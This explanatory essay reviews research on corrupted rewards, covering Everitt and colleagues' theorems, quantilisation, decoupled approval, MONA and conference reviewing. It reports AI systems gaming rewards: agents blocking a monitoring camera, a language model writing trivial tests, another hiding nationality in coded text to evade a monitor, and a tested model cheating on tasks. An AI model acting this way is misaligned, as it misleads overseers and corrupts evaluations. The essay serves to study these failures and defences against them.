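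The two largest models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, recognised a lying scorekeeper more than 99 percent of the time, but they often called an honest one a liar. Qwen made this mistake 38 percent of the time when nothing had changed and 58 percent when the buttons had swapped. Llama's figures were 26 and 48 percent. Under the rules Nik Khah set before the experiment, all of these errors except the 38 percent are discounted. The models also had to answer with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning, so the results may not apply to a model that can reason before answering.

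One check is enough in this game only because, after the fourth round, the scorekeeper either always lies or never lies. In the corrupt reward MDP, each state can have its own error, so checking the shower would not show whether the kitchen sensor works.

### When most states are reliable

Since the general problem is hopeless, Everitt and colleagues made it easier with these assumptions:

- Some states are safe, meaning that their observed rewards are correct. An example is a laboratory where engineers have checked the sensors.
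- At most $q$ of the other states, which they call risky, are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and it can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- Good states are common. For any level $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a share $\delta$ of the risky states have a true reward below $\delta$. At least half of them are therefore worth 0.5 or more.

The last assumption rules out worlds where the only good state is a corrupt one that looks worthless, since no agent could be expected to find it. The assumption that the agent can stay in any state is unrealistic outside toy problems, as the paper acknowledges. But these assumptions are meant to help the agent, so a failure under them is more serious than a failure in a harder world.

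The paper considers an ordinary learner that maximises observed reward and a second agent that maximises expected true reward, using the observed reward only as evidence. The second agent starts with a probability for every possible world and updates them by Bayes' rule. If it concludes that a state with a high observed reward is probably corrupt, it has no reason to go there.

### Why the second agent fails too

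Suppose there are ten risky rooms, and at most two of them are corrupt. The agent can move from any room to any other in one step. It visits all ten and observes a reward of 0.1 in room 1, 0.2 in room 2, and so on up to 1.0 in room 10.

The ordinary learner settles in room 10. But the true reward there may be only 0.1, while the true reward in room 1 is 1.0 and the other eight sensors are correct. This world satisfies every assumption, because it has two corrupt rooms and as many good rooms as there appear to be from the observed rewards. In that case, the learner gets 0.1 per step instead of the possible 1.0, a regret of 0.9.

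The second agent might distrust a perfect score and prefer room 9. But in another possible world, room 9 is worth 0.1 and room 1 is worth 1.0. The agent would observe the same rewards there, so it would still choose room 9. Returning to room 9 would not reveal the mistake, because the sensor would show 0.9 every time. Even a preference for room 1 could be wrong, since all the sensors might be correct.

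In general, whichever room the agent likes best, some world that fits the evidence gives that room the lowest true reward and another room the highest. With $n$ risky states, the average regret per step in that world approaches

$$1-\frac{1}{n}$$

This is 0.9 for ten states and 0.99 for a hundred. The proof requires the agent to have a single favourite after seeing every state, which is true for almost any prior. It also requires at least two states that could be corrupt. If at most one of the ten rooms could be corrupt, the agent could trust room 10, because lowering the value of that room alone would leave fewer good rooms than the assumptions allow.

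The second agent makes the best choice given its beliefs. Suppose it assigns a 95 percent probability to all the sensors being right and 5 percent to rooms 1 and 10 being misreported. Room 10 is then worth 0.955 on average, and staying there has an expected regret of only 0.045 per step. The regret of 0.9 occurs only if the two rooms really are misreported.

This worst case matters more if the errors tend to occur in states the agent seeks out. For an ordinary learner they often do, because it seeks the highest observed reward, and a fault that inflates the reward can make a state look best. Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random. The case against the second agent is weaker, because a good prior could steer it away from the most suspicious states, but it can't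 determine from the rewards it observes whether its prior is good.

The experiments illustrate only the first agent's failure, so the argument about an agent that treats reward as evidence relies on the proof. They used a grid of 25 squares with one corrupt square, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal squares had a true reward of 0.9, and empty squares had 0.1. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, ran for a million steps in each of 100 runs. With one goal square, its average observed reward was 0.92 but its average true reward was 0.009, because the agent spent nearly all its time on the corrupt square. The same happened with four goal squares. A version that chose its actions more randomly had an average true reward of 0.03 with one goal square and 0.11 with four.

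### Does inverse reward design escape?

The second agent's failure seems to count against inverse reward design, which also treats a reward as evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* and the corrupted-reward paper don't cite each other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* compares their methods for dealing with a faulty reward function, but doesn't consider whether the corrupted-reward theorems apply to inverse reward design. The answer below is therefore an inference from the definitions in the first two papers.

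The agents differ mainly in the information they have about how the errors arise. In the corrupt reward MDP, a corrupt state can have any observed reward, whatever its true reward is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give their robot the training environment and a model of how the designer chose her proxy reward, which makes the mirror world less likely.

In the yard, the dirt path is worth 1.5 to the owner and the grass 0.4. In a mirror world with the signs reversed, they are worth −1.5 and −0.4, so the grass is better. With a β of 1, the chance that the owner writes the proxy that favours the dirt path is 75 percent in the first world and 25 percent in the mirror world. A robot that starts from even odds and receives this proxy should be 75 percent sure that it is in the first world, or 96 percent sure with a β of 3. The no-free-lunch proof requires the evidence to be identical in both worlds,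 but here the owner is more likely to write this proxy in the first.

In the training environment, the theorem doesn't apply to inverse reward design if its model of the designer is right. The proxy reward can't confirm that model, because choosing a proxy doesn't prove what the designer wants.

Even then, the method does well only on average. A careful designer still makes a mistake 4 percent of the time in the yard when β is 3. The robot then draws the wrong conclusion, and that is the only outcome that matters under a worst-case measure. Everitt and colleagues note that their results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known, because someone could then write down an uncorrupted reward function. Inverse reward design is an intermediate case in which the robot knows only which relations are likely.

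Outside the training environment, this advantage can disappear. Testing a proxy without lava gives the robot no information about lava, so it is much like the robot that couldn't tell whether to trust its shower sensor. In the earlier example with a shortcut over lava and a longer detour, the shortcut has a regret of 6 if lava is worth −10, and the detour has a regret of 14 if lava is worth +10. The cautious robot takes the detour, even though its worst-case regret is larger.

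The detour may still be the right choice, because regret counts a missed treasure like any other loss. The Lavaland results are consistent with the theorem, since the robot's caution came from its planner and not from anything it had inferred about lava.

Inverse reward design also doesn't help the robot in the shower, because nobody designed the short circuit or tested whether it led to good behaviour, so there is no design choice to interpret. But a robot that gets its reward function before it starts work has no reward signal to take over. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), agents that plan with a preprogrammed reward function are much less prone to hijacking their reward, but an agent that learns its reward function as it goes may have an incentive to influence the data it learns from. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot keeps asking the designer questions, which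 might bring back some of this risk because her answers could also be corrupted.

### Proxies that are almost right

The theorems so far depend on the agent not knowing the true reward, but a related result concerns the proxy reward itself. A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which shows that when an agent has a rich enough range of policies, every proxy is hackable unless it is trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

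Suppose three routes have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1.5 and 2. The routes have the same order under both rewards, so a robot that can only choose one of the three can't hack the proxy. It can if it's allowed to choose between routes at random. If it takes the best route 60 percent of the time and the worst one otherwise, it averages 1.2 on both measures. Switching to the middle route then raises the proxy reward to 1.5 but lowers the true reward to 1.

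With a finite set of policies, there is generally a proxy that differs from the true reward but can't be hacked, as the three routes show. The theorem also proves only that a harmful switch is possible. A robot that fully maximised this proxy would still take the best route.

### The gap in a current model

The difference between observed and true performance also affects tests of current AI systems. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

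The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as success treats the observed score as accurate. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Each method in effect assumes a different relation between the score and the ability it is supposed to measure, and the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest.

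This test shows that the gap can be large even when evaluators are looking for it, but not what a model would learn if developers trained it on such scores. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks, relying partly on other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

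METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice. If later models seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to hide their cheating instead of stopping it.

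## Two remedies for corrupted rewards: cross-checking and limited optimisation

The robot in the shower can't discover that its sensor is broken, because it only learns the shower's reward while it is in the shower. Everitt and colleagues suggest two remedies. The robot can get information about a state while it is in a different state. If that is impossible, it can stop trying to reach the state with the highest observed reward.

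### Judging a state from somewhere else

Suppose the robot can ask a person in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth. The short circuit in the shower doesn't affect what it hears in the kitchen. Feedback that lets an agent learn the reward of states other than the one it is in is called decoupled feedback. In the formal model, an agent in state $s$ receives a pair

$$\langle s', \hat R_s(s') \rangle$$

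where $s'$ is a randomly chosen state and $\hat R_s(s')$ is the reward that $s'$ appears to have from $s$. The second entry is blank if the agent can't judge $s'$ from there. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the agent can judge each state only from that state itself.

Corruption now depends on where the robot is when it gets the feedback. At most $q$ states are corrupt, and feedback the robot gets in them may be wrong about any state. Feedback it gets in other states is either correct or blank.

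The paper's smallest example has two states, and at most one of them is corrupt. Suppose the states are the kitchen and the shower, and each has a true reward of either 0 or 1.

| | Feedback in the kitchen | Feedback in the shower | Possible true rewards (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Decoupled feedback | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

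The ordinary learner can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both sensors to be wrong. With decoupled feedback, every answer except (0, 1) would require both states to be corrupt, so the robot can conclude that the shower is worth 1.

This works only because the two states agree. If the robot learned in the kitchen that the shower was worth 0 and in the shower that it was worth 1, it would know that one of the two values was corrupt, but it would need a third viewpoint to tell which.

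### Safe viewpoints and majority votes

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can get feedback on each one from either at least one safe state or more than $2q$ states. Feedback in a safe state is always correct, so one observation there is enough. Otherwise, the agent takes a majority vote. At most $q$ of the observations are wrong, so at least $q+1$ are right and agree on the true reward.

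In the earlier example of ten rooms with at most two corrupt, five viewpoints are enough. Even if both corrupt rooms gave the same false value for room 10, the other three would outvote them. With four viewpoints, the vote could be tied.

The agent also has to collect these observations. The proof shows that an agent moving at random will judge every state from every available viewpoint in a finite expected time. For a 5 by 5 grid with five actions, the upper bound on that time is about $8 \times 10^{16}$ steps, far more than a robot would need if it deliberately went from square to square.

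Once the agent knows the true rewards, it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The paper also shows that the agent that treats reward as evidence, which could lose 0.9 per step in the ten rooms, now has an average regret that approaches zero. There is a strategy whose average regret approaches zero in every possible world. By definition, the agent does at least as well as that strategy on average across the worlds it considers possible, and it could not do so if it kept losing reward in any of them. Its losses in the ten rooms therefore came from a lack of data, not from its way of reasoning.

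The limit on corrupt states is essential, because if every state could be corrupt in the same way, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again. The limit is plausible for faulty sensors, which usually affect particular places, but less so for human error. For example, a smoker might tell the robot in five different rooms that she is happy smoking, repeating the same mistake each time. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

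### Which methods allow cross-checking

The paper applies the theorem to four ways of learning what people want.

| Method | Where the agent can judge a state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Fails unless nothing is corrupt |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | In states a few steps away | Often has too few viewpoints |
| Learning from stories | Almost anywhere it can hear a story | Can succeed |
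| Occasional careful evaluation by a person | In the laboratory, for example | Can succeed |

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison proposed learning from stories. News reports, novels and fairy tales describe what people do and the consequences, so they contain evidence about what people value. A story can describe any state, and the agent may hear it in many places, so a majority vote is possible. Careful evaluations rely on the other condition. If the agent receives them in a safe laboratory, it needs only one evaluation of each state.

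These verdicts are unproven judgements about what is realistic. Everitt and colleagues worked out informally which states a cooperative robot could judge, and they list a general method for doing so as an open question. They also note that a robot might find a place where the only stories it hears are about its own greatness, which would do little harm if it heard other stories elsewhere. They advise combining sources, as people do when they learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' comments.

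### How a corrupt state can mislead a cooperative robot

Researchers had disagreed about whether corrupted rewards are a problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the robot infers a person's reward from their actions. Some thought the robot was immune because it uses its senses only as evidence and gains nothing by distorting them. Others thought it was as vulnerable as any reinforcement learner.

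The paper gives an example in which the robot goes wrong. Suppose there are two rooms. The robot can move to either one, or it can wait and let a person try to send it to the room she prefers. Her attempts have an effect only when the robot is in room 2. Whenever it waits there, it sees her try to keep it in room 2, yet half the time it ends up in room 1. There are two explanations:

- She prefers room 2, and her attempts to keep the robot there work half the time.
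- She prefers room 1, and her attempts to send the robot there work half the time, but in room 2 the robot's camera misreports what she does.

Both explanations predict exactly what the robot sees. Going to room 1 doesn't help, because nothing she does there makes any difference. If the robot thinks a working camera is more likely than a broken one, it concludes that she prefers room 2 and stays there permanently, which is the worst thing it could do if she actually prefers room 1.

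The example depends on a particular coincidence in how often her attempts succeed, whereas a single inflated reading is enough to mislead an ordinary learner. Everitt and colleagues therefore think cooperative robots may be less vulnerable to corruption. Here, one reliable evaluation of the two rooms, given in room 1, would correct the robot.

### Choosing at random among good options

Cross-checking needs extra data, which may be hard to get. The second remedy, quantilisation, uses only the observed reward. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced the idea in a workshop paper. MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a machine that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, describes a broader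 aim called mild optimisation, in which a system stops once it has achieved its goal fairly well instead of using more resources to look for the best possible score.

*When to use quantilization* restates the definition of Taylor's quantiliser, an agent that starts from a base distribution of actions, such as the trades that human traders make. The agent ranks these actions by its written goal and picks one at random from the top share. If it uses the top 1 percent, it is at most 100 times as likely as the human traders to choose any given trade. So if one in a million ordinary trades would cause a crash, the agent has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing one per choice, whereas a maximiser might choose such a trade every time.

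This guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is itself reasonably safe, and it weakens when the agent makes many choices separately. If a crash requires a particular pair of trades, an agent that picks each trade from the top 1 percent could make that pair up to 10,000 times as often as human traders do.

Everitt and colleagues use a simpler version without human examples. The agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then lists the states whose observed reward is at least a threshold $\delta$, picks one at random, goes there and stays.

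In the ten rooms, a quantiliser with a threshold of 0.55 picks at random from rooms 6 to 10, whose observed rewards run from 0.6 to 1.0. If room 10 is really worth 0.1, the quantiliser averages (0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.62, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary learner. If all the sensors are right, the quantiliser averages 0.8 and the ordinary learner gets 1.0.

### The regret bound

The size of the guarantee depends on the share of states that are corrupt, $q/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of states. If all of them are risky, the argument goes as follows:

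1. Every state on the agent's list has an observed reward of at least $\delta$. At most $q$ of them are corrupt, and at worst those are worth 0. The others are truly worth at least $\delta$.
2. If the list contains $L$ states, the agent avoids a corrupt one with a probability of at least $1-q/L$. Its expected true reward is therefore at least $\delta(1-q/L)$.
3. The earlier assumption that good states are common means that at least a share $1-\delta$ of all states have a true reward of $\delta$ or more. The list is therefore at least about $(1-\delta)|S|$ long. (Corruption may keep a good state off the list, but a state that isn't on the list can't mislead the agent.)
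4. A higher threshold guarantees more reward from the uncorrupted states but makes the list shorter, so a corrupt state is more likely to be chosen. The best compromise is $\delta = 1-\sqrt{q/|S|}$.

With this threshold, the average regret per step is in the long run at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

| Share of corrupt states | Best threshold | Largest regret per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
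| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Under the same assumptions, the other two agents can have a regret close to 1. But the bound rises quickly because of the square root, so one corrupt state in 25 already allows a regret of 0.36. The last row matches the example of ten rooms with two corrupt sensors, where the regret was only 0.38.

Choosing at random improves the worst case. If the agent always picks the same room, that room could be the corrupt one, but if it picks at random, no single world can make all its choices bad. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a sorting algorithm that is very slow on certain lists. Programmers can guard against this by shuffling the items first. Choosing at random would not help the agent if the corruption were itself scattered at random.

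Quantilisation helps most when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 percent more than finishing the course, so the paper suggests that a quantiliser could accept a score about that much lower and choose from many winning routes. This would work only if winning routes outnumbered the ways of circling, which nobody had checked. An agent that takes over its own reward channel might get far more reward than it could honestly, so the threshold would have to be much lower to include honest options.

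### Why ordinary randomness does not help

Many reinforcement learning agents already act randomly some of the time. An ε-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally picks one at random. A softmax agent applies the noisy-rationality formula to its own estimates. Both choose randomly among actions, whereas the simple quantiliser chooses randomly among states, a difference that matters when many actions lead to the same corrupt state.

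Suppose there are 100 actions. One leads to a state that is worth 0.9, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. An agent that acts at random spends 99 percent of its time in the corrupt state and averages a true reward of 0.009. An ε-greedy or softmax agent does no better, because the corrupt state has the higher observed reward. Both states have observed rewards above 0.5, so a quantiliser with that threshold picks each half the time and averages a true reward of 0.45.

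The same problem returns when an agent can't stay in one state and has to choose between whole policies. Most of the high-scoring policies may get their reward from the same corrupt state, so picking one of them at random offers little protection. The general version of the quantiliser therefore uses policies that get their reward from separate sets of states. For example, if a robot patrols four rooms in a loop and two of them are worth 1 point each, each of those two contributes an average of a quarter of a point per step. The agent picks a rewarding state at random and follows the policy that gets reward from it. Policies that get reward from many states are more likely to be chosen and less likely to depend entirely on corrupt ones.

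The guarantee for this version is weak when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewards. The method is also impractical, because the agent has to evaluate every policy. A 25-square grid with five actions has $5^{25}$, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$, policies that assign one fixed action to each square. Everitt and colleagues say the definition is only for theoretical purposes.

### The gridworld results

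Everitt and colleagues also ran the simple quantiliser on the 25-square grid where Q-learning had settled on the corrupt square. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs, next to the value that the quantiliser's definition implies.

| Goal squares | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Implied by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
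| 2 | 0.031 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser did much better than Q-learning in every case, but the results varied a lot between runs because an agent that picks the corrupt square gets almost nothing.

With one goal square, the averages for the two higher thresholds are puzzling because they are far lower than the definition implies. All three thresholds lie between the reward for an empty square (0.1) and the reward for the goal (0.9), so they should all select the same two squares, the goal and the corrupt one. The agent should settle on each half the time and average 0.45 whatever the threshold. With 100 runs, chance would usually move this average by less than 0.09. The results for two and four goals are roughly what the definition implies.

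The gap between the average observed reward and the average true reward equals the share of time the agent spent on the corrupt square, because the two rewards differ only there, and by exactly 1. With one goal, this share was 46 percent for the lowest threshold, 81 percent for the middle one and 93 percent for the highest.

These results also fall below the paper's guarantee. With two squares on the list and one of them corrupt, the agent should average at least $\delta/2$, which is 0.25 for the middle threshold and 0.4 for the highest. It averaged 0.133 and 0.049, so the program probably did not behave as defined. Everitt and colleagues note that the best threshold varied with the number of goals, but don't say why. Aslanides's guide to the software, *AIXIjs*, doesn't describe the quantiliser. The program may have ranked squares by something other than their immediate reward, in which case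 different thresholds could have selected different squares. The conference version of the paper shows only the results for four goals, which are the most favourable.

The experiment doesn't test the regret bound either, because the bound assumes that at most 5 of the 25 squares are worth less than 0.2. Even with four goals, 21 squares were worth less than that.

### Feedback the agent can tamper with

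The corruption function is fixed in the 2017 model, and the paper leaves open what happens when an agent's actions can change it. Later researchers often approached this question by studying whether training gives an agent a reason to tamper with its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues did so with causal diagrams in their 2019 analysis of reward tampering.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction, which might learn to change her preferences so that she is easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the agent draws two independent actions from its policy at every step. It carries out one and learns only from a supervisor's rating of the other. The supervisor rates how good that action would be in the long run, so the agent doesn't need to add up later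 rewards.

Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button adds 10 to the rating the agent receives at that step.

| | Average rating for working | Average rating for pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, which rates the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| Decoupled approval, with the button pressed half the time | 6 | 5 |

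With standard training, the agent learns to press the button. With decoupled approval, it sometimes presses the button while asking about working, so the extra points raise both averages equally. Working stays one point ahead however often the agent presses the button.

The proof for one common training method, policy gradients, takes only a few lines. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(s,k)$ its true rating (here $\delta$ is no longer a threshold) and $c_{s'}$ the amount added in the state $s'$ that the agent's other action leads to. The expected update to the policy $\pi$ is

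$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c_{s'})\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

The added amount can be separated from the query on the right-hand side because the agent drew the two actions independently. The last factor is always zero, since making one action more likely must make others less likely. This leaves the update the agent would have received without any tampering.

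This is true only on average. In the example, a single rating can be off by 10 when the real difference is 1, so learning may be slow. A Q-learning version must also correct for how often the agent asks about each action. Uesato and colleagues found that without this correction, the agent could end up tampering.

The method also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If the button added 10 only to ratings of pressing the button, an agent that pressed it half the time would see an average rating of 5 for pressing and 1 for working, so it would learn to press. The researchers acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't fit their assumption. Decoupled approval can cope with tampering in every state only if the tampering changes all ratings equally, whereas the 2017 theorem allows any error in a limited number of states.

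Uesato and colleagues tested the method with neural networks in REALab, a simulated 3D environment built for studying tampering. They report that standard algorithms tampered, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did the task well. The supervisor was a program that took no account of tampering but rated the task accurately, so the tests don't show what happens when a supervisor misjudges which actions are useful.

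### Limiting how far ahead training looks

Agents trained with decoupled approval are myopic, meaning that training takes only the rating of the current step into account. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use myopic training against reward hacks that take several steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for all the reward that follows it. MONA gives it credit only for

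$$r_{\text{MONA}} = r^I + r^A$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to predict this without seeing what the action actually led to.

One test of MONA uses a gridworld with a camera that monitors how many blocks the agent delivers. The agent should deliver one, but if it blocks the camera's view first, it can deliver two and be rewarded for both. If each delivery is worth 1, blocking the view raises the total from 1 to 2, so ordinary training reinforces it. Under MONA, blocking the view earns no reward by itself, and training doesn't credit it with the reward from later deliveries. This works as long as the overseer sees no reason to approve of blocking the view, even if she doesn't recognise it as sabotage.

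They also trained language models based on Gemini 1.5 Flash on two two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct answer, so almost trivial code would pass. Over ten training runs with each method, ordinary training led to a higher measured reward, but MONA led to better code according to a separate set of high-quality tests.

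In the other task, the model rewrote a loan application and then decided whether to accept it. The applicant's nationality affected how the simulated loan turned out, but a monitor checked the rewritten text for mentions of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the text using a code and then use it to make the decision. MONA prevented this without giving the overseer any extra information.

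Because Farquhar and colleagues designed all three environments to reward hacks spread over several steps, the results don't show how common such hacks are in practice. In the experiments, better predictions from the overseer improved the results, but even noisy predictions could work well. When the overseer's approval depended on actual outcomes, multi-step hacks could return even though training was myopic.

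MONA and quantilisation limit optimisation differently. A quantiliser may plan far ahead, but it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring option. A MONA agent still looks for the highest score at each step, so it tends to choose any action that is rated too highly. Quantilisation needs good options to outnumber corrupt ones, while MONA needs an overseer who can predict which actions will be useful.

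An agent trained with MONA won't learn strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend training the models of early 2025 with MONA, both because of this drawback and because they considered the risks from systems at the time limited.

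Training with MONA still rewards an agent for persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. A language model that tells users what they want to hear does this in a single step. Decoupled approval would not solve this, because persuasion raises the rating of one particular action, and the method cancels only errors that affect all ratings equally.

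## Which problems reviewers accepted

Two of the four papers, the corrupted-reward paper and the obedience paper, appeared in IJCAI 2017's "AI and Autonomy track", which the *Proceedings of the Twenty-Sixth International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2017) list separately from the main track. Everitt and colleagues write in a footnote to the longer version of the corrupted-reward paper that IJCAI accepted a shorter version for this track. Milli and colleagues noted on their preprint of the obedience paper only that IJCAI had accepted it.

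"The Off-Switch Game" and "Inverse Reward Design", both by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, were main-track papers. The first appeared at IJCAI 2017 among the papers on multi-agent systems, and the second got a talk at NIPS 2017, where most accepted papers got only a poster. Neither of the two lesser-known IJCAI papers was in the main track. These records don't show which part of the AAAI 2016 programme included the paper by Evans and colleagues.

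### The special track at IJCAI

The theme of IJCAI 2017 was autonomy, and the organisers set up the special track around it. They invited papers on the technical, philosophical, legal and social sides of autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, drones and personal assistants. The track was to focus on the benefits and potential risks of autonomy, and one of the suggested questions was how people and machines would interact. A paper on whether robots should follow orders clearly fit the track.

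The rest of the programme had a similar emphasis. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the obedience paper, opened IJCAI's main conference with a keynote called "Provably beneficial AI". That afternoon, a panel discussed whether autonomy was a current opportunity or a future threat.

Under the published rules, the special track was no easier to get into than the main track. IJCAI set the same submission deadlines, page limit and selection criteria for both: originality, correctness, clarity, significance and presentation. Authors in both tracks submitted anonymously and could respond to the reviews before the final decision. The special track had its own chair, Michael Luck of King's College London. Its call for papers describes the main track's four-tier committee but not who would review special-track papers. The reviewers may have been the same people or a smaller group with an interest in autonomy.

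IJCAI accepted 660 of the 2,540 submissions to its regular track, or 26 percent, according to the conference programme, *26th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence*. The obedience and corrupted-reward papers were two of the 12 papers in the autonomy track. The programme doesn't give the number of submissions to that track.

The closest available comparison is a special track on a different theme at IJCAI 2018. According to IJCAI's *Preface* (2018), that track accepted 6 of 26 papers (23 percent), while the conference accepted 710 of 3,470 (20.5 percent). One acceptance more or less would have changed the track's rate by about 4 points, so there is no sign that it was easier or harder to get into. If the 2017 track was about as selective, it received around 50 submissions, but this is a guess.

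The page limit probably affected what the reviewers could check. IJCAI submissions could have six pages of text and one of references, with no supplementary material. An accepted paper could have up to two more pages for a fee. The corrupted-reward paper by Everitt and colleagues takes up nine pages in the proceedings, the most that IJCAI allowed. Even that version omits the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem and the puzzling quantiliser results for a single goal square. The reviewers read a shorter submission, so they probably saw neither.

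### What the NIPS reviewers wrote

NIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted, but IJCAI and AAAI did not, so reviewers' reasons are public for only one of the four papers.

All three reviewers of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' reward-design paper liked the problem. Reviewer 1 called the formulation "quite elegant" and was pleased that one approximation turns a written reward function into a set of imaginary demonstrations. Reviewer 2 found the topic highly relevant to NIPS and the idea very interesting. Reviewer 3 thought the problem was relevant to the real world and the paper was well written.

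The reviewers had doubts about the experiments and the explanation. Reviewer 1 considered the experiments the main weakness. The toy problems worked as a proof of concept, but this reviewer wanted the method tested on a real-world task with rewards that came from a person. Ratner and colleagues met part of this request the next year by having people write the reward functions, though still for gridworlds and a simulated arm.

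Reviewer 2 had the most serious objection, which was that the explanation of the normalising constant seemed to mix up true and proxy rewards. The reviewer worried about "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper", and suspected that the notation was at fault and the code for the experiments was probably correct, but could not tell from the text. After the authors replied, Reviewer 2 understood the derivation much better and changed the score. The published reviews leave out the scores, so the size of the change is unknown.

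Reviewer 2 also asked what prior the robot should have over true rewards. This was a good question because the robot's beliefs about untested terrain such as lava come entirely from its prior.

Reviewer 3 asked mostly for clarification. The paper described the proxy rewards as picked at random and then as fitted to examples, did not explain the error bars on its bar charts, and did not clearly define reward hacking. The reviewer also wondered whether the method needed its maximum entropy assumption. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses one because many rewards fit the same behaviour, but here the designer has already supplied a reward function, which narrows the possibilities.

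None of the three reviewers objected to the problem or mentioned the long-term risks that had motivated it, although Reviewer 1 referred to value alignment, the problem of getting a machine's goals to match people's. They also didn't raise what now look like the biggest weaknesses of the experiments, such as judging the robot only by whether it touched lava. One formula still lacks a β in the published version, so the review process didn't catch every error in the mathematics.

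One reviewer of another NIPS 2017 paper, by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences, noted that it had "little theory and no guarantees". The reviewer still recommended it because the problem was important, the approach was interesting and the experiments were well conducted. Inverse reward design had roughly the opposite strengths, with a new formal problem and very simple experiments. Interest in the problem seems to have helped make up for each paper's weakness. This is only weak evidence that NIPS reviewers favoured such problems, because reviews of accepted papers are usually positive.

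### Four small models

The four papers have different subjects and methods, but they are similar in scale.

| Paper | Evidence of what a person wants | Errors the model allows | Main result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Choices | False beliefs and temptation | A program that infers preferences and errors together | Maps with a few restaurants, compared with the judgements of online participants |
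| Milli and colleagues | Orders | Random mistakes by the person, and a robot with the wrong noise level or features | Proofs about when a robot should disobey | Simulated choices among ten actions |
| Everitt and colleagues | A reward signal | Any error, usually in a limited number of states | Proofs that learning can fail, and two remedies | A grid of 25 squares |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | A written reward function | Random mistakes in choosing a proxy | A new inference problem and approximate solutions | Random maps with four kinds of terrain |

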